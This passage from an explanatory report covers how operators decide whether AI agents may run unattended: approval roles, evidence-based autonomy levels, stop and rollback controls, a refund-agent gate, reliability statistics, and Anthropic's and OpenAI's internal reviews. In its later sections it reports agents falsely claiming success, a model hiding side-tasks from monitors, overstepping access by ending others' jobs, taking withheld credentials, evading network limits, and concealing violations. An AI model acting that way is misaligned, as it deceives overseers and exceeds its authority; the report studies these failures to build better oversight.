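The team that built the agent knows it best and should recommend whether to activate it, but it should not decide, because it has an interest in seeing its work used. The person accountable for the losses should decide, such as the head of the department whose money or customers are at stake. Someone responsible for security or safety should hold a veto over the firm limits. That person can stop an activation but can't order one, so adding a veto never makes activation easier. If the head of department can overrule the veto whenever the business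 case is strong enough, the gate is compensatory again, regardless of the written rule.

An approval should state the tasks and hours it covers, the limits on money and volume, the date it expires and the changes that cancel it. Amazon's practice is a reasonable starting point for the last two. AWS's *Gaining adoption* describes a team that begins a new review when someone proposes a new feature or a change of architecture, and reviews the full service at least once a year. A year is probably too long for agents, because models change so often.

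The record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. AWS's *The ORR tool* describes software in which teams record their results, residual risk and remaining work. For an agent, the operator should add the configuration, the limits and the date it set them, all test results including failures, and the names of those who approved or objected. Without the failures, a later reader can't tell how many attempts the agent needed to pass.

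### More evidence for more autonomy

A single gate suits a single decision, but many operators will want to give an agent more freedom as evidence builds up. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) of Intel propose a series of gates for coding agents. Their system, also called Soei, records what an agent claims to have done and looks for independent proof of it.

| Level | The agent may | The person | Evidence required first |
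|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves the changes | A record of which edits really succeeded; the share of unverified work, reported at handover |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Reviews only unverified or contested claims | Proof or a warning flag for every claim; unverified work within a set target; no leaked credentials |
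| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audits samples | A trace of the exact file versions in every handover; proof for a target share of completed claims; alerts for contested ones |
| L4 | Merge and release code within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | A signed record of origin for each product; completion confirmed by independent tests; a log that allows exact replay; automatic withdrawal if performance drops |

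Khan and K S use the word "unattended" only for L4, but an agent can already run unattended at L2, where nobody approves its steps and a person reads only the doubtful results afterwards. The evidence required at L1 helps a person who is checking the work, but from L2 on it has to replace some of that checking.

In their pilot, ordinary practice fell far short of these gates. They analysed 45 real sessions with a coding agent and estimated that 23% of the episodes in which it changed code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of the 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, only 42% had proof, compared with a proposed L3 target of at least 95%. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

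The prototype also counts a failed test as "proof", because it detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed. An agent could reach 95% on this measure and still deliver broken code. The independent tests at L4 would fix this, but Khan and K S have not built them yet, so their levels are best read as a design for a gate that nobody has yet shown to work.

The most useful part of the design is automatic demotion. An agent earns a level for one class of task and loses it when repeated tests or evidence from live work push a measure past its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. Promotion requires a new assessment. It makes sense for demotion to be easier because a mistaken demotion leaves some work undone until a person looks into it, while a late one lets the harm continue. There may also be nobody available at night to decide.

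### What must be in place outside the agent

Some criteria concern the operator rather than the agent. These make good entrance criteria in NASA's sense, because there is little point in judging an agent's behaviour if nobody can stop it. Yang proposes putting the controls under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine. The agent can request permission, but it can't change the policy, the limits, the audit log or the means of shutting it down. If the policy is missing or a credential has expired, the controls deny the request. Yang has not reported building this system, so the argument for it is based only on its design.

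The operator needs a stop control that can halt the agent without the agent's cooperation, and must have tested it. A good test covers what happens to unfinished actions and queued work, since stopping the model does not recall a payment already sent. The operator should also practise restarting the agent. AWS's *Example ORR questions* asks teams whether they have practised restarting their service and have written instructions for doing so.

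The gate also needs a rehearsed rollback. In software, this usually means restoring the previous version, and Amazon's sample questions include whether that happens automatically before a faulty release breaks the team's service commitments. Restoring an agent's previous version does not undo its past actions, so the operator needs a second procedure for correcting records, recovering money and notifying people who received a wrong message.

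Software that the agent can't alter should enforce limits on spending and access. Yang's design caps computing power, time, storage, network use and money, and issues credentials that expire quickly and cover only a narrow task. These caps limit the damage if every other safeguard fails.

The agent must not be able to alter the record of its own actions. Soei's log gives each entry a code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry invalidates every later code. In the pilot, this log took up 20% as much space as the raw transcripts, and the system detected a deliberate alteration. The operator should keep a copy of the latest code where the agent can't reach it, because an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes. The log should also leave out secrets. In the pilot, raw transcripts from 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked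 like passwords or access keys.

Finally, the operator must name a person who is on call while the agent runs, so that somebody has the access, knowledge and authority to act. The agent is still unattended, since that person may be asleep until an alarm sounds. Amazon's sample questions cover whether teams have held a practice incident to check that alarms work and that on-call engineers can quickly diagnose and repair a failure.

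### From offline tests to wider use

An operator should have some evidence about an agent before giving it real work, but the rest can come only from real work. In a staged rollout, the operator uses the evidence from each stage to justify the next.

Offline tests come first, with the agent working on invented or prepared tasks in a closed environment. The operator can safely include rare dangers there, such as a broken tool or a hostile message, but the tasks cover only situations the testers thought of.

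In a replay test, the agent works on recorded real tasks with no live effects. Google has long done something similar with a "dark launch", in which a new service receives a copy of part of the live traffic and the system discards its responses. Agents are harder to test this way because an agent may ask the customer a question that no employee asked, and the recording then contains no answer. The operator must simulate an answer or leave the case out. If it leaves out many cases, it tests the agent only where it behaves like the staff.

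Supervised use shows how the agent handles live systems and current requests. The operator must count every error that the supervisor prevents as a failure, or the agent will get credit for the supervisor's work. Supervision can also hide what an agent does when nobody answers its questions. Towards the end of this stage, the supervisor should therefore watch without helping and step in only to prevent harm.

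The agent then runs unattended on a small number of low-value tasks, and staff check the results soon afterwards. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for repeated failed steps and unusual sequences of tool calls, because many failures appear in the trajectory before they do any damage. If the results remain good, the operator can widen the agent's use, but should change only one thing at a time, such as the volume, the permissions or the kind of task, so that it can trace a new problem to its cause.

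An agent should never promote itself to a higher level of autonomy. Yang's scale of autonomy runs from explaining without acting to scheduled work with no user present. Under this scheme, an agent may reduce its own autonomy when risk rises, but only the owner or an external policy can raise it above the set ceiling.

### A gate for an agent that issues refunds overnight

Suppose an online shop receives about 200 refund requests a night, with an average value of $35. It wants an agent to read each request, compare it with the order and the refund policy, then pay it, refuse it or leave it for the staff. The agent can read orders and request refunds through the payment system. It can't browse the web, write free-form emails or change customers' details.

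The agent's developers recommend whether to activate it, and the head of finance makes the final decision. The security lead and the operations manager can each veto activation. They agree on the following gate before testing.

| Criterion | Limit | Evidence | Who decides | If the agent or operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | Model version, prompt, tools and permissions match the tested ones | Automatic comparison before each night's run | Engineering lead | The agent does not start |
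| Recipient and amount | Money goes only to the original payment method, and never exceeds the price paid | Direct attempts to get the payment system to break both rules | Security lead (veto) | Block until the payment system refuses |
| Wrong refunds | Under 1% of requests | Replay of 1,000 recorded requests, with answers checked by two employees | Head of finance | Block; if inconclusive, one extension of 2,000 requests |
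| Undecided requests | At most 15% | The same replay | Customer service manager | The manager may accept up to 25% |
| Honest reports | Every refund the agent reports matches a payment, and every payment a report | Comparison with payment records during supervised use | Head of finance | Block |
| Conduct during faults | No duplicate payments and no attempts to find another route | 200 test runs with the order or payment system cut off | Security lead (veto) | Block |
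| Hostile messages | No forbidden refund or disclosure of data | 500 requests containing hidden instructions, unseen by the developers | Security lead (veto) | Block |
| Maximum loss | $150 a refund and $5,000 a night | Attempts to exceed both caps | Head of finance | The agent does not start |
| Stop control | No new payments one minute after a stop | Two drills, one of them at 3 a.m. | Operations manager (veto) | The agent does not start |
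| Repair | Staff find and correct a night's wrong refunds by noon | Rehearsal with 50 planted errors | Operations manager (veto) | Stay under supervision |
| Person on call | A named person answers within 15 minutes | A test call every evening | Operations manager (veto) | The agent does not start that night |

Only the limit on undecided requests allows a trade-off, because a request that waits until morning does little harm. The 1% limit on wrong refunds allows two a night, or about $70 at the average value, and the shop can compare that amount with the cost of a night shift. The payment system enforces the rules on recipients and amounts because 500 harmless responses to hostile messages would not prove that the next response will be harmless.

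After the replay, the agent works under supervision for three weeks. It then runs unattended for 30 nights with caps of $40 a refund and $500 a night before it gets the full limits. The approval lasts 90 days and ends early if the model, the prompt, the tools or the refund policy changes. Each morning, staff check 50 of the night's decisions. If they find seven or more wrong refunds in a week's sample, twice the 1% limit, the agent automatically goes back to supervised use.

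Suppose the agent meets every other criterion but pays 6 wrong refunds in the 1,000 replayed requests. That is 0.6%, but the 95% confidence interval extends above 1%. Under AgentAssay's method, 3 errors or fewer would be a pass and 17 or more a failure. Because 6 is neither, the result goes to the head of finance, who orders the one extension of the test that the gate allows. The gate doesn't allow a second, because an operator who can keep adding requests until the agent passes will eventually approve a bad agent.

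If the agent makes 9 errors in the next 2,000 requests, its total is 15 in 3,000. The interval then runs from about 0.3% to 0.8%, and the agent moves on to supervised use. If it makes 25 errors, the total is 31 and the interval still includes 1%. The agent then stays off live payments until the developers have changed it and the shop has tested the new version from the start.

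## How much evidence of reliability is enough?

If an operator can tolerate a failure once in a thousand runs, about 3,000 runs without that failure are enough evidence, and a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many runs. The runs must be separate cases and resemble the real work, but tests of agents often meet neither condition. For harms that must almost never happen, no feasible amount of testing is enough, so the operator needs other evidence or a way to contain the harm.

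### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99% of the time. If a single wrong step spoils the task and the errors are independent, the agent finishes correctly with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 99% of its tasks correctly, it would have to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong can still finish most of its long tasks. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it finishes about 90% of its tasks. Errors also cluster. If the same 1% error rate comes entirely from the hardest tenth of the tasks, the agent gets one step in ten wrong on those tasks. It fails nearly all of them and none of the others, so it again finishes about 90%. Operators therefore can't calculate an agent's task completion rate from its error rate per step, and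 should measure whole runs.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each input. If the shop's refund agent makes a serious mistake on 1 request in 1,000 and handles 200 requests a night, it has an 18% chance of making at least one serious mistake on any given night and a 99.8% chance over 30 nights.

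### How many clean runs support a limit

The operator can turn this formula round to find the length of a test. If an agent's true failure rate is p, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs enough clean runs to bring that probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 runs. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of runs needed is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so 600 clean runs support a limit of 3/600, or 0.5%.

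| Failure limit | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at 200 runs a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 2 nights |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 nights |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 nights |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million | 41 years |

Car makers use the same calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives it for automatic emergency brakes from the industry standard ISO 21448, using distance driven instead of runs.

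A confidence of 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass one such test in twenty. It doesn't give the probability that the agent will keep working without failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone with no earlier opinion of a system, after watching it run for some time without a failure, should expect only a 50% chance that it will run as long again without one. By this calculation, a refund agent that has handled 2,995 requests over 15 nights without a serious mistake has an even chance of getting through the next 15 nights without one.

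Tests that allow no failures also reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 fails a tenth as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. The operator can decide beforehand to allow one failure, which lengthens the test to about 4,740 runs but gives the same agent a 92% chance of passing. Allowing one failure is sensible for wrong refunds, but not for a failure so severe that a single case should mean the agent needs more development.

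After a failed test, Betschinske and colleagues require a new test rather than an extension of the old one. The refund agent's gate allows a single extension, and even though the shop planned it in advance, it gives a bad agent another chance to pass. To correct for this, the shop should split its 5% allowance for error between the two times it checks the results. In the example with 15 errors in 3,000 requests, this would raise the upper end of the interval from about 0.8% to 0.9%, which is still below the 1% limit.

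### Which runs count as evidence

An operator could reach 3,000 runs by giving an agent 300 tasks ten times each. But if the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the repeats add no evidence, and the operator has only 300 cases, which support a limit of 1% rather than 0.1%. With real agents, chance usually plays some part in each run, so repeats add some evidence, but less than new tasks would. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, therefore don't count repeated runs of one task as new cases. They also group related cases, such as those from one patient or customer, when they calculate a result's uncertainty.

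Running a task repeatedly is still useful for measuring consistency. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. For example, two agents might each succeed in 80% of their runs. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, so it scores 0.36. If the operator can recognise the tasks the consistent agent fails, it can give them to someone else, but this doesn't work for the inconsistent agent, which can fail on any task.

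All the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested had only modest consistency, even though the researchers turned off the setting for random variation wherever they could. Between the models released in early 2024 and those released in mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The score rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of general tasks that involve web research and files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

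Most of the models still finished their tasks when the researchers made tools fail. That result measures only completion, and an agent can complete a task by using broader permissions than it needs, as the earlier experiment with narrow and broad tools showed. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, so an operator should test several wordings of each request but count them as one case. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, so they give operators a reason to run their own tests but can't predict how a particular agent will perform.

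Test results also apply to real work only if the test cases are a representative sample of that work. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to derive a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

A change in the mix of tasks can push an agent's error rate over its limit. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 0.1% of simple requests and 3% of disputed ones. If a tenth of the test requests are disputed, its overall error rate is 0.39%, below the shop's 1% limit. After Christmas the disputed share rises to 40%, and the error rate becomes 1.26%, even though the agent hasn't changed. An operator who has measured each kind of request separately can predict this and leave disputed requests to the staff. Separate measurements don't help with a kind of request nobody has seen before, or with a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

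### Using human review to reach a target

An agent that is not reliable enough to work alone may still be useful if a person checks the right part of its work. READY, a framework from Chatrath and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, measures how much checking is needed.

The operator first defines success for the job. The definition can cover how the agent worked as well as its answer. For example, an audit might count as successful only if the verdict is right and the agent followed the required procedure. The operator also sets a target for reliability, the share of cases that end in success after any human review.

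The next step is to choose a review policy. In the simplest kind, the agent finishes each case and states its confidence. The operator accepts the result if the confidence is above a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. Reliability is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. Using one set of cases, the operator looks for the cheapest policy that meets the target. If every review costs the same, that is the policy with the fewest reviews.

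The operator then freezes the policy and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If the operator changes the policy after seeing these results, the changed policy needs a new set of test cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". The researchers set a reliability target of 76%, used 375 audits to choose the thresholds, and tested them on the other 375.

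The thresholds were chosen to reach 81% on the first set, five points above the target, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of cases usually does worse on the next. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review (first set) | 72.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
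| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% | 10.9% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% | 76.2% |
| Lower confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% | 72.5% |
| Qualifies at 76% | Yes | Yes | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review, mainly because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Given one correct and one incorrect audit, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance.

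The exact gap between the two systems means less than it seems to, because a threshold can only fall between confidence values that an agent uses. Both systems overshot the target for this reason. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five values, and the only policy that met the target sent every case to a person.

**Running with no review.** If nobody reviews anything, c is 1 and reliability is the agent's own success rate. To meet a target that allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong, a system needed to get nearly 80% of 375 cases right. The best of the 16 systems reached 75.7% on the first set, so none qualified. Stricter targets required far more review, and at 85% every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. The study therefore doesn't support using any of these systems on clinical audits without review.

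It does support a middle course, in which the agent works unattended overnight and leaves its doubtful cases in a queue for a reviewer to check before anyone relies on the results. This works only when the results can wait. If an agent's actions take effect immediately, its success rate without review has to meet the limit.

Even with a review queue, an operator should look beyond the combined accuracy. Sonnet 5's 85.6% is an average of its accuracy on cases accepted without review, about 84%, and an assumed 90% for the reviewers. Good reviewers can't help a patient whose incorrect audit was accepted without review, so the gate for an unattended agent needs a separate limit on errors among accepted cases.

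The 90% reviewer accuracy is also an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers got only 68% right, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. Reviewers could well fall short of 90%, because the policy sends them the cases the agent found hardest. An operator should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases.

Finally, READY treats all failures alike unless the operator adds a limit on severe ones, which Chatrath and colleagues make optional.

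### Agents that report success without checking

An operator can only count the failures it finds out about, and agents sometimes report work as finished without having checked it. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. A language model first turns the goal into a plan of stages, each with a check that a computer can run. The model then works in a series of short, fresh sessions. In each one, it reads the saved plan, does one piece of work, runs the check for that stage and saves the result. The system marks the task as done only if every check has run and passed, regardless of the model's own confidence. Otherwise it retries a limited number of times, then stops and records that it has not succeeded.

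Deng proves that a task marked as done really is done under three assumptions:

- A check passes only if the thing it tests for is true.
- The software offers no way to mark a task as done without passing the checks.
- The checks together cover the whole goal.

Programmers can inspect and test the software for the first two. Coverage is harder to guarantee because a language model writes the plan. In an early trial, one goal required a file called "hello.py", but the plan checked for "hellopy.py", so the agent satisfied the plan without meeting the goal. Deng then added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work begins, first by matching text and then with another model.

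Deng's main experiment compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent reflects on its mistakes and tries again, and StateFlow, which divides work into stages but doesn't require checks to pass. It used 70 coding tasks, including 50 real software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark and 20 small problems with traps. Three models attempted each task five times under each system, with ten minutes per attempt.

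| Outcome of 1,050 runs | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and reported success | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Failed but reported success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Stopped without reporting success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Succeeded without reporting it | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Share of success reports that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Deng's table lists 85 genuine successes for Goal-Autopilot, which would bring the total to 1,055 runs, but the success rates elsewhere in the paper imply 80 successes, which would bring it to 1,050.

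Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. But it reported success in few runs, and one in nine of those reports was false. In 750 attempts at real software repairs, it succeeded at none and falsely reported success five times. An operator who plans to act on an agent's reports should therefore measure the share of success reports that are false, as well as the share of all runs that end in a false report of success.

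Most of the improvement came from refusing work. In 866 of the 928 runs that stopped, the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did anything. Deng credits the rule that checks must run and pass, but the experiment can't separate that rule's effect from the audit's, because StateFlow, the comparison meant to isolate the rule, lacked both. Deng's confidence interval for false reports, 0.38% to 1.62%, is also probably too narrow, because it treats repeated attempts at one task as separate cases.

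The tradeoff may still suit an unattended agent, since someone can pick up a stalled job in the morning, while a false report may lead other people or software to rely on work that doesn't exist. But an agent that stalls in 88% of its runs is of little use. The safest lesson from Goal-Autopilot is to use outside checks, preferably ones the agent didn't write. The refund agent's gate includes such a check, because the shop compares the agent's reports with its own payment records.

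### Failures too rare to test for

When a failure could kill people, reliability can require more test runs than anyone could complete. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered an aircraft system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

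Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to project how quickly each would improve as programmers removed its faults. They projected that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because testers tend to meet the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one study of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

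Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same kind of argument about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three, driverless cars must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. Only a large fleet already in service, such as Waymo's, can drive that far.

Software agents are easier to test in one respect, because an operator can run many copies at once. Three million runs of ten minutes each would take one copy 57 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in three weeks. Testing to a limit of 1 in a million is therefore expensive but feasible. Butler and Finelli allowed for a similar exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets their one-in-a-billion target.

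In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The weak points were now the simulation and the method of deciding whether each result was correct. Agents have both problems. The operator would need three million different, realistic tasks, and since nobody can read three million trajectories, a program or another model would have to judge them. If it didn't recognise some kind of harm, it would count every instance as a clean run.

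Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, although others often said they had. How much testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money to collect it.

### What can supplement testing

**Breaking the harm into stages.** Some harms happen only if several things go wrong in turn, and an operator can test each one separately. Suppose the refund agent makes a forbidden payment only if a request contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them, and the payment system lets the payment through. The shop finds hidden instructions in 1 request in 1,000. It then tests the agent on 299 such requests and the payment system on 299 forbidden payments, and neither fails. Each test supports a failure rate below 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives less than 1 forbidden payment in 10 million requests, with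 at least 90% confidence. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 23 million ordinary requests, or 315 years of work.

The calculation holds only if the forbidden payments in the test resemble those that a deceived agent would request, and if hostile messages arrive at the assumed rate. Attackers may send far more of them once they find one that works. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing, including this one, and found that each had a significant gap or weakness and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

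**Adding independent safeguards.** *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW approached the problem for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, three sensors look for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the design cuts the testing by a factor of 100.

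Independent failure is plausible for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner because they work on different physical principles, but much less so for software. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

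Two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same text. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its cases wrong, and a second model that checks its work misses 1% of errors in a general test. If their failures were independent, a mistake would go undetected in 1 case in 10,000. If the second model instead misses half of this agent's mistakes, one goes undetected in 1 case in 200. The operator should therefore test the second model on the agent's real mistakes.

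A simple safeguard of a different kind is more promising. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* analyses systems with two different channels without measuring how their failures are related. For an agent, the other channel could be a spending limit in the payment system. Such a rule can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and perhaps to prove correct, which nobody can do for a large language model. A proof covers only the rule as written, so engineers also have to test that the payment system applies it.

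A good track record adds less evidence than people tend to expect. If a team has built n agents and all of them proved safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. After ten successes that is about 92%, even on the generous assumption that the new agent is similar to the old ones. Combining a good record with a long test without failures strengthens the case but, by their estimate, not nearly enough to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

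For most agents in offices, the best supplement is to make the catastrophic outcome impossible or limit its damage to what the operator can bear, as the refund agent's nightly cap does. The operator then no longer needs to know how rare that outcome is. An agent that controls a chemical process may have no equivalent cap. If neither tests nor safeguards can show that such a system is safe enough, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options. The operator can leave it switched off, or society can openly decide to accept a higher risk.

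## How do AI developers decide whether their own agents may run unsupervised?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide mostly by judgement. Each has described one case in detail. In both, the company tested a new model, let employees use it as an agent, and relied on monitoring to catch what the tests had missed. Neither account gives a maximum allowed failure rate, and in both the most worrying behaviour appeared only after activation.

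A developer is an unusual operator because it builds the agent, runs it and judges whether it is ready, often before anyone outside the company has tried the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, identifies heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned system, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. Because a developer's agents work close to the systems that produce later models, a misaligned agent could influence the training of those models and the evidence about their safety.

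### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Until February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions went straight into coding tools, where they could work without a person's approval. Training results for Claude Mythos Preview then pointed to an unusually large jump in ability. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could do damage from inside the company's systems, so for the first time it added a day of testing before general internal use.

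The company limited the first deployable version to a small testing group for 24 hours and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. During that time, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen light checks in parallel.

Some of the checks tested directly for bad behaviour. In an automated audit, one model tested Mythos Preview in invented scenarios and another judged its behaviour. The team also ran the audit while suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising a test, since a model that recognises one may behave better than usual. Security specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

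The team also checked how far it could trust its evidence. It examined the model's ability to evade safeguards, signs that the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills, and how much reasoning the model could do without writing the steps down for a monitor to read.

The check closest to real work was a replay test. The team ran the model on a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents, then used monitoring software to examine the results.

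The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block, and staff received access on 24 February.

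As Anthropic describes it, the review seems to have let good results on some checks offset bad results on others, since Anthropic names no single result that would have prevented activation. Nearly all the checks concerned safety. The model's clearest operational weakness, claiming to have done work it had not done, did not prevent activation. Anthropic considered these false claims harder to spot than before but still detectable, which is reassuring only for runs that someone checks.

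### What one day of testing missed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with versions earlier than the final one. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. It published internal technical material on a public site against a user's wishes. It obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company also admits it did not know how much risk the earlier versions posed when it first let staff use them.

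Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. The auditing model could not easily simulate very long sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would give the model. The one-day limit encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures.

The review was also unlikely to catch attempts to hide a violation, which occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

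A larger sample might not have been enough, though. Every test that isolated Mythos Preview's own tendencies suggested that it was safer than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The added danger came from its greater ability and from employees giving it wider access and watching it less closely. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A replay of last week's prompts is likely to miss this danger, because employees wrote those prompts for weaker models. Mythos Preview would also have satisfied a rule that a new agent must behave at least as well as the old one.

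The model had shown some warning signs in training, where it tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, always to complete the task. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour before activation, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. Stricter activation criteria would have kept the agent away from live credentials and shared jobs until supervised use had settled that question.

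### How the review has changed

Anthropic judged the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools its staff actually use. The company's August 2026 risk report describes a later form of the review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the newer review is short for practical reasons and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. Most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic began with limited use of an internal system called Model 2 in places with better controls.

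The limited start is an improvement because the company can watch long sessions before the agent reaches everything else. Relying on earlier versions is a weakness because Mythos Preview's behaviour changed a great deal between versions. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, because such use may be the most dangerous step.

His argument is especially strong for Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no plan to release the model, so it only has to pass the internal decision and will not get a later, fuller review before a public launch.

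Anthropic's risk ratings also depend partly on comparisons between models. In July 2026, it rated Claude Opus 5's alignment risk as very low, reasoning that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had the same rating, and showed no new worrying properties. If the first model's risk is rated too low, the same error can carry over to every model rated by comparison with it. In August, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

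Live monitoring has continued to reveal behavior that tests left uncertain. Anthropic reported that live monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, caught rare cases in which the model worked around safeguards, even though it was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints.

### How OpenAI paused and restarted an agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model and then saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had not revealed.

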